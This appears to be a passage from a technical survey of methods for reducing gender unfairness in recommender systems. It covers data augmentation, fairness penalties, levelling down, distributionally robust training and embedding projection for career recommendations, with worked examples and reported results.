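The assumption of shared preferences is not strictly true even in the data that Chen and colleagues used. They compared the films that women and men chose using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It was 0.13 in the MovieLens training data, so the models had some difference in taste to learn from. It was 0.49 among the correct recommendations in the top 20, and they conclude that the model amplified the difference. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because there are far fewer correct recommendations than training records, and small counts vary more from film to film.

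Borrowing training records from another group can make recommendations worse for both groups when their tastes differ. Suppose 40 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men would choose a romance, the reverse holds for a war film, and 30 per cent of each group would choose a comedy. A recommender that can show only one film, and uses only the user's gender, should show women the romance and men the war film. It is then right 40 per cent of the time for both groups, so there is no utility gap. If half of each group's training records instead come from the other group, the romance and the war film each appear to have a 25 per cent chance of being chosen by either group, while the comedy still has 30. The recommender therefore shows everyone the comedy, which achieves perfect recommendation independence but lowers its accuracy to 30 per cent for both groups.

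If fewer than a third of the records are borrowed, the romance still ranks above the comedy for women and the lists do not change. A cap on invented data therefore limits both the damage and the effect. Real recommenders use much more information about each user than gender, which should protect people with long histories better than people with short ones.

In *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) criticise Chen and colleagues' method on these grounds. When they re-ran it on the graph network LightGCN, NDCG@10 fell from 0.202 to 0.187 on MovieLens and from 0.197 to 0.170 on Last.fm. Their measure of gender differences, which uses shares rather than counts, improved on both data sets. Accuracy may have fallen because the method erased real differences in taste, or because of noise in the invented items.

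There is little reason to accept such a loss for films and music. With job advertisements, however, an employer or a regulator may want the recommender to ignore the difference between women's and men's past clicks. The assumption would then be a decision about how the system should behave, and low accuracy on past clicks would be a weak objection to it. Chen and colleagues did not test their method on jobs.

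Another way to protect individual taste is to add very little artificial data for each person. For each sampled user, *From Head to Tail* (2026) uses a language model to choose one interaction from ten candidates and adds it to the user's history. On data sets with good item descriptions, the candidates resemble what the user already likes. The paper aims at fairness between groups of items, not groups of users, and nobody has yet shown that its method would narrow a gender gap.

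### Adding links for the worse-served group

In *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, Boratto's team adds artificial interactions only for the group with the lower accuracy, and chooses them by their effect on the utility gap between groups. The method needs a graph network, in which a new link between a woman and a film changes her embedding, and therefore her recommendations, without retraining.

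The team first trains the recommender as usual and then freezes its weights. Every possible new link gets an adjustable number that starts at −5. A sigmoid function squeezes this number to a value between 0 and 1, initially about 0.007, and the link becomes active once the value reaches 0.5. The method then adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$\left(\overline{NDCG}_A - \overline{NDCG}_B\right)^2 + \beta\, d,$$

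where $d$ grows with the number of added links and $\beta$ is 0.5. NDCG jumps whenever two items swap places, so it has no useful gradient, and the team uses a smooth approximation during this search. "Counterfactual" refers to the question behind it: which interactions, had they taken place, would have made the recommendations equally accurate?

Because the number of possible links is huge, the team also tried rules to narrow the choice. One rule limited it to users for whom the base model found no relevant item. Others limited it to the 35 per cent of users with the fewest interactions, or to the 20 per cent of items that the worse-served group prefers most strongly. The team kept whichever rule left the smallest gap on validation data, the tenth of each history set aside for such choices.

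On MovieLens 1M with LightGCN, the gender gap disappeared on the validation data, but a gap of 0.014 remained on the test data, where overall NDCG was 0.135. A year later, Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with nine graph models and five data sets in *Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering*, and reported accuracy before and after augmentation. The table shows some of their results for gender, including failures.

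| Model and data set | NDCG@10 | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, MovieLens | 0.125 → 0.130 | 0.0170 → 0.0006 |
| SGL, MovieLens | 0.125 → 0.130 | 0.0178 → 0.0003 |
| NGCF, MovieLens | 0.134 → 0.137 | 0.0227 → 0.0125 |
| LightGCN, Last.fm | 0.173 → 0.171 | 0.0295 → 0.0139 |
| SVD-GCN, MovieLens | 0.132 → 0.061 | 0.0220 → 0.0041 |
| AutoCF, MovieLens | 0.071 → 0.000 | 0.0077 → 0.0001 |
| NGCF, New York check-ins | 0.079 → 0.084 | 0.0024 → 0.0130 |

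The first row is the best evidence so far that changing the data can raise women's scores rather than just lower men's. The overall score, the gap and the share of women together imply that women's NDCG rose from about 0.113 to 0.130, while men's stayed at about 0.130. Balancing had no similar effect on the personalised models in the previous section.

Some of the women's gain may come from more recent data. The search uses the women's validation choices to decide which links to add, and these choices are newer than the training data, so they better predict what the women will like next. The men's embeddings don't benefit from newer data, which would probably have improved men's recommendations too. A fairer comparison would give the base model everybody's validation data.

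The lower rows show cases where the method failed badly. AutoCF and SVD-GCN reached a small gap because their accuracy collapsed. Boratto and colleagues suspect that SVD-GCN failed because its frozen weights no longer suited the altered graph. In the New York check-in data, the gaps were small to begin with but grew for most models. The researchers attribute this partly to the smaller data sets, where patterns of unfairness in the validation data may not carry over to the test data.

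This approach evaluates the links by women's own choices, so it does not require women and men to like the same things. However, if the links that help most lead to films that women already favour, the recommendation lists of women and men may grow further apart as the utility gap shrinks. Neither study measured recommendation independence, so it is unknown whether this happened.

### Removing links and weakening features

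In machine learning, data augmentation also includes making altered copies of existing data. The method by Xu and colleagues makes a second version of the graph with some links removed and a second version of the embeddings with some features weakened, but it adds no interactions.

To choose the links, the method compares two models, one trained only for accuracy and one trained to ignore gender. If the second model gives a film a lower score than the first, relative to the other films the user has watched, the method treats the link as sensitive. It keeps such a link with probability $e^{-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the drop in relative score, so a drop of 0.2 leaves an 82 per cent chance. This description follows Xu and colleagues' formulas, although their introduction states the opposite rule.

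The method chooses the features by training a second set of embeddings to predict gender. It gives less weight to features where a user's ordinary embedding resembles the gender-predicting one. The training loss also penalises statistical dependence between the two sets of embeddings, as well as differences between the altered version and the original.

The tests used MovieLens 1M and a Last.fm data set with 48,386 users. Xu and colleagues report the divergence between the items recommended to women and to men, rather than the utility gap. With LightGCN as the base model, this divergence fell from 0.292 to 0.118 on MovieLens and from 0.286 to 0.102 on Last.fm. NDCG@10 rose from 0.202 to 0.214 on MovieLens and from 0.197 to 0.200 on Last.fm. These are averages over ten runs, and they are much better than the results Xu and colleagues got when they re-ran Chen and colleagues' method.

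But most of the improvement comes from the penalty on dependence rather than from altering the data, so the method is mainly evidence for in-processing. Without the penalty, the divergence on MovieLens fell only to 0.246, about a quarter of the full reduction. Without removing links, it still fell to 0.125. The gain in accuracy does not depend on the penalty, as NDCG was slightly higher without it.

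### Fake profiles that widen the gap

Artificial users can also make a recommender less fair. Wang and Ge (2026) found in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* that fake profiles injected by an outsider can widen the accuracy gap between women and men. The gap widened with both neural collaborative filtering and LightGCN, on both MovieLens and Last.fm. It also widened when the recommender's training loss included a fairness penalty.

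On MovieLens, the NDCG gap grew by less than 0.001 in every test, which is too little for users to notice. On Last.fm, it grew far more, and recommendations for women became less accurate in all four models. A fairness penalty acts only on the data the recommender receives and cannot distinguish real users from fake ones. A service that anyone can join therefore has to screen new accounts and, after each retraining, measure the gap again on users it knows to be real.

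## Penalising group gaps in the training objective

A recommender trained on altered data usually still has a single aim, which is to predict people's choices as accurately as possible on average. In-processing can change that aim, so that training also counts unequal treatment of groups as an error. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, did this with the penalised loss $L_{total} = L + \lambda\,U$, where $U$ is a measure of unfairness. They set the fairness weight $\lambda$ to 1 throughout. Their base model is matrix factorization for ratings, with one extra number for each user and each item:

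$$\hat{y}_{ui} = p_u^\top q_i + b_u + c_i.$$

Here $b_u$ reflects how generously user $u$ rates, and $c_i$ reflects how much people generally like item $i$. The accuracy loss is the average squared error plus a small term that keeps the embeddings small.

### Five measures of unfairness

Yao and Huang take university courses as their example. In 2010 women received only 18 per cent of bachelor's degrees in computer science, so most ratings of computing courses come from men. Even if every student rates honestly, a model trained on those ratings may underestimate how much women would enjoy these courses.

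Let $e_{A,j}$ be the model's average error for women on course $j$, which is the average prediction for the women who rated it minus the average rating they gave. A positive value means that the model overestimates. Let $e_{B,j}$ be the same for men. With $n$ courses, and with $\bar{y}_A$ and $\bar{y}_B$ for the average predictions over all courses, the five measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
U_{value} &= \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_j \left|\, e_{A,j} - e_{B,j} \,\right| \\
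U_{absolute} &= \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_j \big|\, |e_{A,j}| - |e_{B,j}| \,\big| \\
U_{under} &= \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_j \left|\, \max(0,-e_{A,j}) - \max(0,-e_{B,j}) \,\right| \\
U_{over} &= \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_j \left|\, \max(0,e_{A,j}) - \max(0,e_{B,j}) \,\right| \\
U_{parity} &= \left|\, \bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_B \,\right|
\end{aligned}$$

Underestimation matters most where missing a recommendation has serious consequences, such as when a gifted student never hears of a subject. Overestimation matters where each recommendation takes a lot of time to check. The last measure, which Yao and Huang call non-parity, is the only one that doesn't depend on what people actually like.

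Suppose women give a programming course 3 stars on average and men give it 4. The table compares four models on this one course.

| Average prediction for women and men | Value | Absolute | Under | Over | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5 and 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3.5 and 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.0 and 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model in the first row is exactly right on average, yet non-parity is 1. The second model exaggerates the difference between women's and men's ratings, but absolute unfairness is zero because both errors are half a star. The third has perfect parity, although it overestimates women's ratings and underestimates men's. The fourth underestimates both groups' ratings by a full star, and all four error-based measures are zero.

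These measures also do not detect errors that cancel out within a group. If the model's predictions are two stars too high for half the women and two stars too low for the other half, $e_{A,j}$ is zero. Yao and Huang describe absolute unfairness as capturing the quality of prediction for each group, but their formula averages the errors before taking the absolute value. None of the five measures evaluates ranked lists, so a low value does not guarantee a small utility gap in NDCG.

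### When tastes differ between groups

Non-parity comes from earlier work by Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues. Yao and Huang argue that it is a suitable target only where preferences are unrelated to the sensitive attribute. If women and men like different things, an accurate model will predict different average ratings for them, and penalising that difference moves the predictions away from their actual preferences.

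They tested this on simulated data with 400 students and 300 courses of three kinds: courses that most women like, technical courses, and courses that most men like. Each student likes a course of a given kind with a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, and rates it +1 or −1. Half the students are women. One in five women tends to like technical courses, compared with four in five men, so the true average score for a technical course is −0.36 among women and +0.36 among men. Students also rate some kinds of course more often than others. For example, women with no interest in technical subjects rate 60 per cent of the courses that most women like and 20 per cent of the technical ones.

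The uneven population and the uneven rating habits each raised the base model's error and all four error-based measures, and together they raised them most. Non-parity rose with uneven rating habits but not with the uneven population. Yao and Huang then trained the model on data with both imbalances, using each penalty in turn, and tested it on unseen ratings.

| Penalty | Error | Value | Absolute | Under | Over | Non-parity |
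|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.443 | 0.107 | 0.544 | 0.362 |
| Value | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.199 | 0.324 |
| Absolute | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.400 | 0.294 |
| Under | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 0.060 | 0.456 | 0.357 |
| Over | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.228 | 0.321 |
| Non-parity | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.453 | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.251 |

The results support their argument. The non-parity penalty reduced non-parity and slightly worsened everything else, while the value penalty improved every measure. It cut the error by more than half, which is surprising because a penalty normally reduces accuracy somewhat. The unpenalised model may have been poor. Earlier in the experiment, Yao and Huang plotted its error under the same two imbalances on a scale that ran only to 0.14.

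The effects were much smaller on real data. Yao and Huang filtered MovieLens 1M to 1,006 films in five genres and the 2,953 users who had rated at least 50 of those films. The error was 0.887 without a penalty.

| Measure | Without a penalty | With a penalty on that measure | Error with that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.234 | 0.223 | 0.886 |
| Absolute | 0.126 | 0.124 | 0.887 |
| Under | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.888 |
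| Over | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.885 |
| Non-parity | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.887 |

The penalties barely reduced accuracy, but the four error-based measures fell by only 2 to 5 per cent. Non-parity fell by 72 per cent, probably because training can lower it just by shifting $b_u$ for every man or every woman.

MovieLens is also a weak test of the argument about tastes, because women and men give similar ratings on average. Both give action films 3.45 stars, and the largest difference, for musicals, is 0.21 stars. They differ much more in what they choose to watch. The average man had rated 83 action films and the average woman 52. Yao and Huang add that when ratings are sparse, fairness on the training data does not always carry over to new ratings.

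### Penalties that aim at independence

In *Model-Based Approaches for Independence-Enhanced Recommendation*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2016) pursue a different goal, recommendation independence. They give the example of matching job applicants with employers, where social fairness requires that gender and race play no part. The penalty contains no true ratings because of this goal.

Matching the averages is a weak form of independence. Suppose predictions are normally distributed with an average of 3.5 stars for both women and men, but a standard deviation of 0.5 for women and 1.0 for men. A system that recommends anything above 4.5 would then recommend about 16 per cent of items to men and 2 per cent to women. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018) therefore developed penalties that also match the variance. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes three penalties from this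 work, which are easy to add to a training loss because they are differentiable. *Learning Fair Canonical Polyadical Decompositions using a Kernel Independence Criterion* (2021) lists them as mean matching, the Bhattacharyya distance and mutual information.

Mean matching compares only the two averages. The Bhattacharyya distance measures how little two distributions overlap. For normal distributions with means $\mu_A, \mu_B$ and standard deviations $\sigma_A, \sigma_B$ it is

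$$D = \frac{(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}{4(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{2\sigma_A\sigma_B}.$$

In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.11, so the penalty still applies when the averages match. Mutual information measures how much knowing a user's gender helps predict the score, and it is zero when the scores are independent of gender.

Yao and Huang's objection still holds where differences in taste are harmless, as with films. When published methods were later re-run, independence improved in one case but the utility gap grew.

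### Adding the penalty to a neural network

Yao and Huang tested their penalty only on matrix factorization, and they computed it over the whole training set at every step. Even with matrix factorization, the value penalty increased training time on the simulated data from 13 seconds to 44. But the penalty depends only on the model's predictions, so researchers can also add it to a neural network, as some have done for career recommendations.

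A neural network usually trains on small random batches of users. For each batch, the software computes every user's loss, averages it separately over the women and the men, and takes a training step on

$$L_{batch} = \bar{\ell} + \lambda \left|\, \bar{\ell}_A - \bar{\ell}_B \,\right|,$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss over the whole batch. Because NDCG has no useful gradient, the penalty compares losses instead, and closing the gap in loss need not close the gap in NDCG.

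This version also drops the item-by-item comparison. A batch of 1,000 interactions spread over 3,000 films contains most films once or not at all, so it seldom includes both a woman and a man to compare on the same film.

Even the overall averages are noisy. In a batch of 28 women and 72 men whose individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.11. The penalty therefore reacts to gaps that are only sampling noise. A common remedy is to keep a running average of each group's loss, which changes only slightly with each batch. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) uses moving averages in this way for fairness between groups of items.

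The penalty can also fail when a deep network memorises its training data. The training losses of both groups then approach zero, and so does the penalty, but a gap may remain on new data. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) reports a review of fairness methods for image recognition, none of which had used held-out data to determine error rates. The paper concludes that these methods probably reduced inequality by making the models worse in general.

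### Levelling down

A penalty on the gap between groups shrinks whenever the groups get closer, even if the only change is that the better-served group is worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down and consider it a widespread fault of fairness methods. They give the example of a cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Once the system detects as many cases among Black patients as it can, it can still reduce the gap, without helping anyone, by missing more cases among white patients.

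The same can happen in a recommender. Suppose women are 28 per cent of the users and have an average loss of 0.60, while men have 0.40.

| Model | Women's loss | Men's loss | Average loss | Gap | Average plus penalty, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.456 | 0.20 | 0.656 |
| Only men served worse | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Women served better, men slightly worse | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.464 | 0.05 | 0.514 |

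Training will prefer the last model if it can reach it. But if women's histories are too short for the model to serve them any better, the second model still beats the base model, even though it harms men and does nothing for women. Collecting the terms shows why. As long as women have the higher loss,

$$L_{total} = (0.28 + \lambda)\,\bar{\ell}_{women} + (0.72 - \lambda)\,\bar{\ell}_{men}.$$

A small $\lambda$ only shifts weight from men's loss to women's, as reweighting the data does. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.72, men's loss has a negative weight, so increasing that loss lowers the training objective.

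To see how often levelling down happens, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap closed partly because the worse-off group did better and partly because the better-off group did worse. They could not tell whether the better-off group's loss was necessary for the worse-off group's gain. Levelling down is also hard to detect in Yao and Huang's results, because they give the overall error but not the error for each gender. The overall error on MovieLens barely changed, so there cannot have been much levelling down on that dataset, but a small amount would not show.

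Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether levelling down is ever acceptable. Strict egalitarians value equality in itself, so they think a world where everyone is equally badly off is better in at least one respect than an unequal one. Prioritarians, who care most about benefits to the worst off, and sufficientarians, who want everyone to have enough, do not support harming one group when no other group benefits. The objection to levelling down is weaker for job recommendations than for film and music recommendations, because job applicants compete for the same vacancies.

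Levelling down can also hurt the group that a method is meant to help. In *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) tested the existing method CatFAIR on MovieLens 1M. CatFAIR penalises differences between women and men in the share of each genre in their lists, whether or not the films are relevant. It closed the gap in romance films by giving women worse recommendations, halving their accuracy for romance.

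### Penalties and targets that protect accuracy

One way to avoid levelling down is to compare the worse-served group with a fixed standard instead of with the other group:

$$L_{total} = L + \lambda \max(0,\; \bar{\ell}_{women} - c).$$

If $c$ is 0.40, the men's loss in the base model, making men worse off no longer reduces the penalty. In the table above, the second model's total then rises to 0.80, against 0.656 for the base model. Men may still lose some accuracy because both groups share the same network, but only where women gain. *In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) takes a similar approach by strengthening training for the disadvantaged group, which in that paper means less active users rather than a demographic group.

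Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require a system to reach an acceptable level of performance for every group. Taturyan and colleagues apply a similar idea to recommendation, with a target for each film genre. They imagine the share of women among the users varying, and require average accuracy in each genre to stay near its target $t$ whatever the share. This amounts to the condition

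$$\gamma^2\sigma^2 + (\bar{u} - t)^2 \le \delta,$$

where $\gamma$ is the gap between women and men in that genre, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the share of women, $\bar{u}$ is the average accuracy over the different shares, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The first term limits the gap. The second prevents the method from closing the gap by letting accuracy sink far below the target.

The method mixes 19 existing rankers, choosing how often to use each, instead of training a new model. On MovieLens, with targets at 90 per cent of the base model's accuracy, it narrowed the gender gap in every genre and changed each genre's accuracy by less than 10 per cent. With targets at 100 per cent, no mixture met the conditions in four of the ten random splits of the data. In a simulated job market, the method kept a single ranker when targets were 90 per cent or more, because no mix of the available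 rankers could narrow the gaps without serving people worse. A company that got this result would at least know that it needs better data or a better model.

### Training for the worst-served group

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) drops the gap from the objective altogether. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \bar{\ell}_g(\theta),$$

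where $\theta$ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers. Making the better-served group worse cannot lower this maximum, so training has no incentive to level down. Equally, the objective gives the better-served group no protection until it becomes the worst-served one.

In practice, training gives each group a weight and updates it after every batch by

$$w_g \leftarrow w_g \, e^{\eta \bar{\ell}_g},$$

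then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast they change. Suppose two groups start at 0.5 each and have losses of 2 and 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first group's weight rises to 0.525 after one batch, and to 0.88 if the difference lasts for 20 batches. The model then takes a training step on the weighted loss.

Wen, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, tested this on a neural recommender with one network for users and another for items. They grouped the 138,000 users of a larger MovieLens data set by their taste for popular films, not by gender or age. Small groups appear only a few times in each batch, so their losses fluctuated and made the weights unstable. To address this, they also tried updating the weights from running averages of the losses. The table shows recall among the top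 100 recommendations.

| Training | Blockbuster fans | Mixed taste | Niche taste | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.457 | 0.261 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
| Weighted by group size | 0.460 | 0.260 | 0.192 | 0.357 |
| DRO | 0.443 | 0.282 | 0.218 | 0.358 |
| DRO with running averages | 0.451 | 0.288 | 0.222 | 0.365 |

With running averages, the worst-served group gained 0.029 and the best-served group lost 0.006. Giving small groups more weight did not help, which fits the earlier evidence that group size is often not the cause of poor recommendations. DRO instead gives more weight to groups with high loss, whatever the cause.

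Wen and colleagues also simulated ten rounds in which a recommender learns from reactions to its own suggestions. With ordinary training, the relevance of recommendations for people with niche tastes fell from 0.3 to 0.09, while the overall average barely changed. With DRO, relevance for people with niche tastes stayed roughly level.

### Doing without demographic labels

DRO in this form requires a group label for every training user. A variant called conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this by training, in each batch, only on the fraction $\alpha$ of users with the highest losses. With a batch of 100 users and $\alpha = 0.3$, the model learns from the 30 users it currently serves worst.

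*Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation* (Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on SASRec, a neural network that predicts the next item from a user's history, using data from 22,178 visitors to an online shop. The study grouped visitors by their taste for popular products and, separately, by the length of their history, but DRO can use only one of these groupings at a time. The table gives NDCG@20, and its DRO results use the running-average version.

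| Users | Ordinary | DRO by taste | DRO by history length | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche taste | 0.212 | 0.218 | 0.225 | 0.228 |
| Popular taste | 0.238 | 0.246 | 0.253 | 0.257 |
| Short history | 0.186 | 0.194 | 0.202 | 0.207 |
| Long history | 0.236 | 0.245 | 0.280 | 0.279 |
| All | 0.223 | 0.230 | 0.237 | 0.241 |

CVaR gave every group better recommendations than ordinary training did, without using any labels. But the gap between people with niche and popular tastes widened slightly, from 0.026 to 0.030. A penalty on that gap would therefore have increased, even though recommendations improved for both groups.

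Acharya and colleagues recommend CVaR partly because services often do not know their users' age or ethnicity. They expect their results to extend to such attributes, but did not test this. CVaR can help women as a group only if women are over-represented among the users with the highest losses. If women are 28 per cent of all users and 33 per cent of those with the highest losses, their share of the training rises by only five percentage points. Some of the highest losses will also belong to people whose behaviour is erratic, and extra training on them does little to improve the model. *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (2020) raises other concerns about DRO without known groups: it makes training noisier, its results depend on how one defines the worst case, and it often ends up equivalent to ordinary training. Checking whether a particular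 group has benefited still requires labels for a sample of users.

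## Removing gender from career recommendations

Stereotyped recommendations do more harm for careers than for films or songs. A careers service also has very little career data per person, since most people have only one or two occupations or college majors. In *Debiasing Career Recommendations with Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering*, Islam, Keya and colleagues (2021) therefore learn about people mainly from what they like in general. In their Facebook data, 29,081 people liked about 185 pages each, but only 13,362 stated a major, and nobody stated more than one.

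A deep network that has only one major per person to learn from can easily memorise the majors instead of learning what sort of person chooses them, and this overfitting tends to exaggerate stereotypes. The likes contain far more information, but some of it is about gender. For example, people who like the Barbie page may be more likely to be women and less likely to study computer science, so a model that learns from likes may recommend computer science to women less often.

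### From likes to careers

The method, neural fair collaborative filtering (NFCF), first trains an ordinary neural collaborative filtering model on films or Facebook pages, where differences between women and men are acceptable. This pre-training gives every user an embedding of 128 numbers.

NFCF then looks for the direction in which women's and men's embeddings differ on average. With $\bar{p}_A$ for the average embedding of the women and $\bar{p}_B$ for that of the men, the gender direction $v$ and the corrected embedding $p'_u$ are

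$$v = \frac{\bar{p}_A - \bar{p}_B}{\|\bar{p}_A - \bar{p}_B\|}, \qquad p'_u = p_u - (p_u \cdot v)\,v.$$

The inner product $p_u \cdot v$ measures how far user $u$ lies along the gender direction, and the formula subtracts that amount. Sunipa Dev and Jeff Phillips earlier did the same with word embeddings, using first names to find the direction. Computing $v$ requires gender labels, but the same formula applies to everyone, so a new user's embedding can be corrected without one.

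Finally, the model learns about careers. Each career gets a new, random embedding, while the network keeps its weights from pre-training and continues to adjust them. The corrected user embeddings stay fixed, so this step cannot put gender back into them. But the careers data has its own imbalance, which the network could still learn, so Islam and colleagues add a fairness penalty to the loss:

$$L_{total} = L + \lambda \max(0,\; \epsilon_{mean} - \epsilon_0).$$

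Here $\epsilon_{mean}$ is the average over all careers of a measure called differential fairness, and $\epsilon_0$ is a target, which they set to 0. If $\bar{y}_{A,i}$ and $\bar{y}_{B,i}$ are the average scores of career $i$ among women and men, then, apart from a small smoothing constant,

$$\epsilon_i = \max\left( \left|\ln \frac{\bar{y}_{A,i}}{\bar{y}_{B,i}}\right|,\; \left|\ln \frac{1-\bar{y}_{A,i}}{1-\bar{y}_{B,i}}\right| \right).$$

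If the average score for engineering is 0.30 among men and 0.10 among women, the first term is $\ln 3 = 1.10$, the second is 0.25, and $\epsilon_i$ is 1.10. If the averages are equal, $\epsilon_i$ is 0. The penalty therefore promotes a form of recommendation independence for each career separately, but it compares only average scores.

### The projection in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings have two numbers instead of 128, and there are two women, Ana and Bea, and two men, Carl and Dev. The women's average embedding is (3, 4) and the men's is (0, 0). Dividing the difference by its length, 5, gives $v$ = (0.6, 0.8).

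| User | Embedding | Component along $v$ | Corrected embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (7, 1) | 5 | (4, −3) |
| Bea | (−1, 7) | 5 | (−4, 3) |
| Carl | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Dev | (−2, −1) | −2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Ana's component is 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5. Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) leaves (4, −3). Both groups now average (0, 0).

The correction also removes information unrelated to the gap between the groups. Carl and Dev are both men, but their embeddings differed mostly along $v$, so the distance between them shrinks from 4.5 to 2. If that difference reflected their interests, the model can no longer use most of it.

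### Tests on occupations and college majors

Islam and colleagues tested NFCF on MovieLens 1M, using films to predict a person's occupation, and on the Facebook data, using pages to predict a person's major. After they removed schoolchildren, retired and unemployed people, and those who gave no occupation, MovieLens had 3,558 men and 1,362 women in 17 occupations. The Facebook data had 5,053 men and 8,309 women in 169 majors.

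The hit rate is the share of test users whose real career appears among the model's top recommendations. On MovieLens, these are the top five of 17 careers. On Facebook, the model ranks the user's real major against 100 randomly chosen ones, and the top ten count as recommendations. Random guessing would score about 0.29 on MovieLens and 0.10 on Facebook. The table shows the deep model with and without pre-training and with each correction.

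| Model | MovieLens: hit rate | MovieLens: $\epsilon_{mean}$ | Facebook: hit rate | Facebook: $\epsilon_{mean}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training, no correction | 0.570 | 0.244 | 0.402 | 0.785 |
| Pre-training only | 0.667 | 0.188 | 0.559 | 0.376 |
| Pre-training and projection | 0.667 | 0.097 | 0.557 | 0.363 |
| Pre-training and penalty | 0.665 | 0.120 | 0.556 | 0.314 |
| All three (NFCF) | 0.670 | 0.083 | 0.551 | 0.302 |

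Pre-training has no fairness component, but it accounts for 85 per cent of the total fall in $\epsilon_{mean}$ on Facebook, compared with 35 per cent on MovieLens. This supports the idea that overfitting to scarce careers data was a large part of the problem. Pre-training also made the model much more accurate.

On MovieLens, the projection alone lowers $\epsilon_{mean}$ more than the penalty alone. On Facebook, the projection barely changes it, and the penalty accounts for nearly all of the reduction. Combining the two corrections gives the lowest $\epsilon_{mean}$ on both data sets. Absolute unfairness, one of Yao and Huang's five measures, also fell with both, from 0.022 to 0.009 on MovieLens and from 0.027 to 0.024 on Facebook.

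The corrections barely reduced accuracy. NDCG fell by less than 1 per cent on both data sets, and the slightly higher hit rate on MovieLens amounts to four or five people out of 1,476. This is partly because the team chose the fairness weight, 0.1, by looking for the fairest setting that lowered NDCG by no more than 2 per cent on validation data. The experiment does not show how much accuracy would be lost by bringing $\epsilon_{mean}$ close to zero.

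Earlier methods did worse than NFCF. Balancing the training data by gender, as Ekstrand's team had done, lowered $\epsilon_{mean}$ for the deep model without pre-training from 0.785 to 0.442 on Facebook, but it also lowered the hit rate from 0.402 to 0.315. Matrix factorization with a penalty on absolute unfairness came close to NFCF's fairness on MovieLens, with an $\epsilon_{mean}$ of 0.096 and a hit rate of 0.588, but on Facebook its hit rate was only 0.163, not far above guessing. These methods had no pre-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrections. The NFCF team also left out a simple baseline, recommending the most common careers to everybody. That list would satisfy recommendation independence perfectly, and comparing its hit rate with NFCF's would show how much NFCF gains from using information about the user.

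### Who gets which career

Women are 27 per cent of the computer science students in the Facebook data and 48 per cent of those to whom NFCF recommends computer science first. For homemakers on MovieLens, the share of women falls from 97 to 50 per cent. However, neither dataset has equal numbers of women and men. If these percentages are based on plain counts, recommendations independent of gender would match women's share of users, which is 62 per cent on Facebook and 28 per cent on MovieLens. In that case, a man is still about 1.8 times as likely as a woman to have computer science recommended first, down from 4.4 times as likely to study it in the data. A woman is still 2.6 times as likely as a man to have "homemaker" recommended first.

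Islam and colleagues list the majors each model most often ranks first. The deep model without pre-training or corrections tends to recommend computer science, medicine, law and finance to men, and nursing, elementary education and cosmetology to women. With NFCF, the lists for women and men are nearly the same, and psychology and English literature lead both. But computer science, medicine, law and finance drop out of the men's ten most frequent majors without entering the women's, and nursing appears on both lists. Some of the convergence therefore came from recommending prestigious or well-paid subjects less often to men. This resembles levelling down, and it does little to bring more women into computing, which is one of the team's reasons for building the system.

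### What a linear projection leaves behind

Subtracting the gender direction makes the group averages equal. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from embeddings, proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier, meaning one that relies on a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, from achieving a lower expected loss than a classifier that ignores the embedding. *Null It Out* (2020) instead starts from the direction that a trained classifier uses. Removing that direction once is not enough, because other directions also carry part of the information, so the method has to train a new classifier and repeat the step many times.

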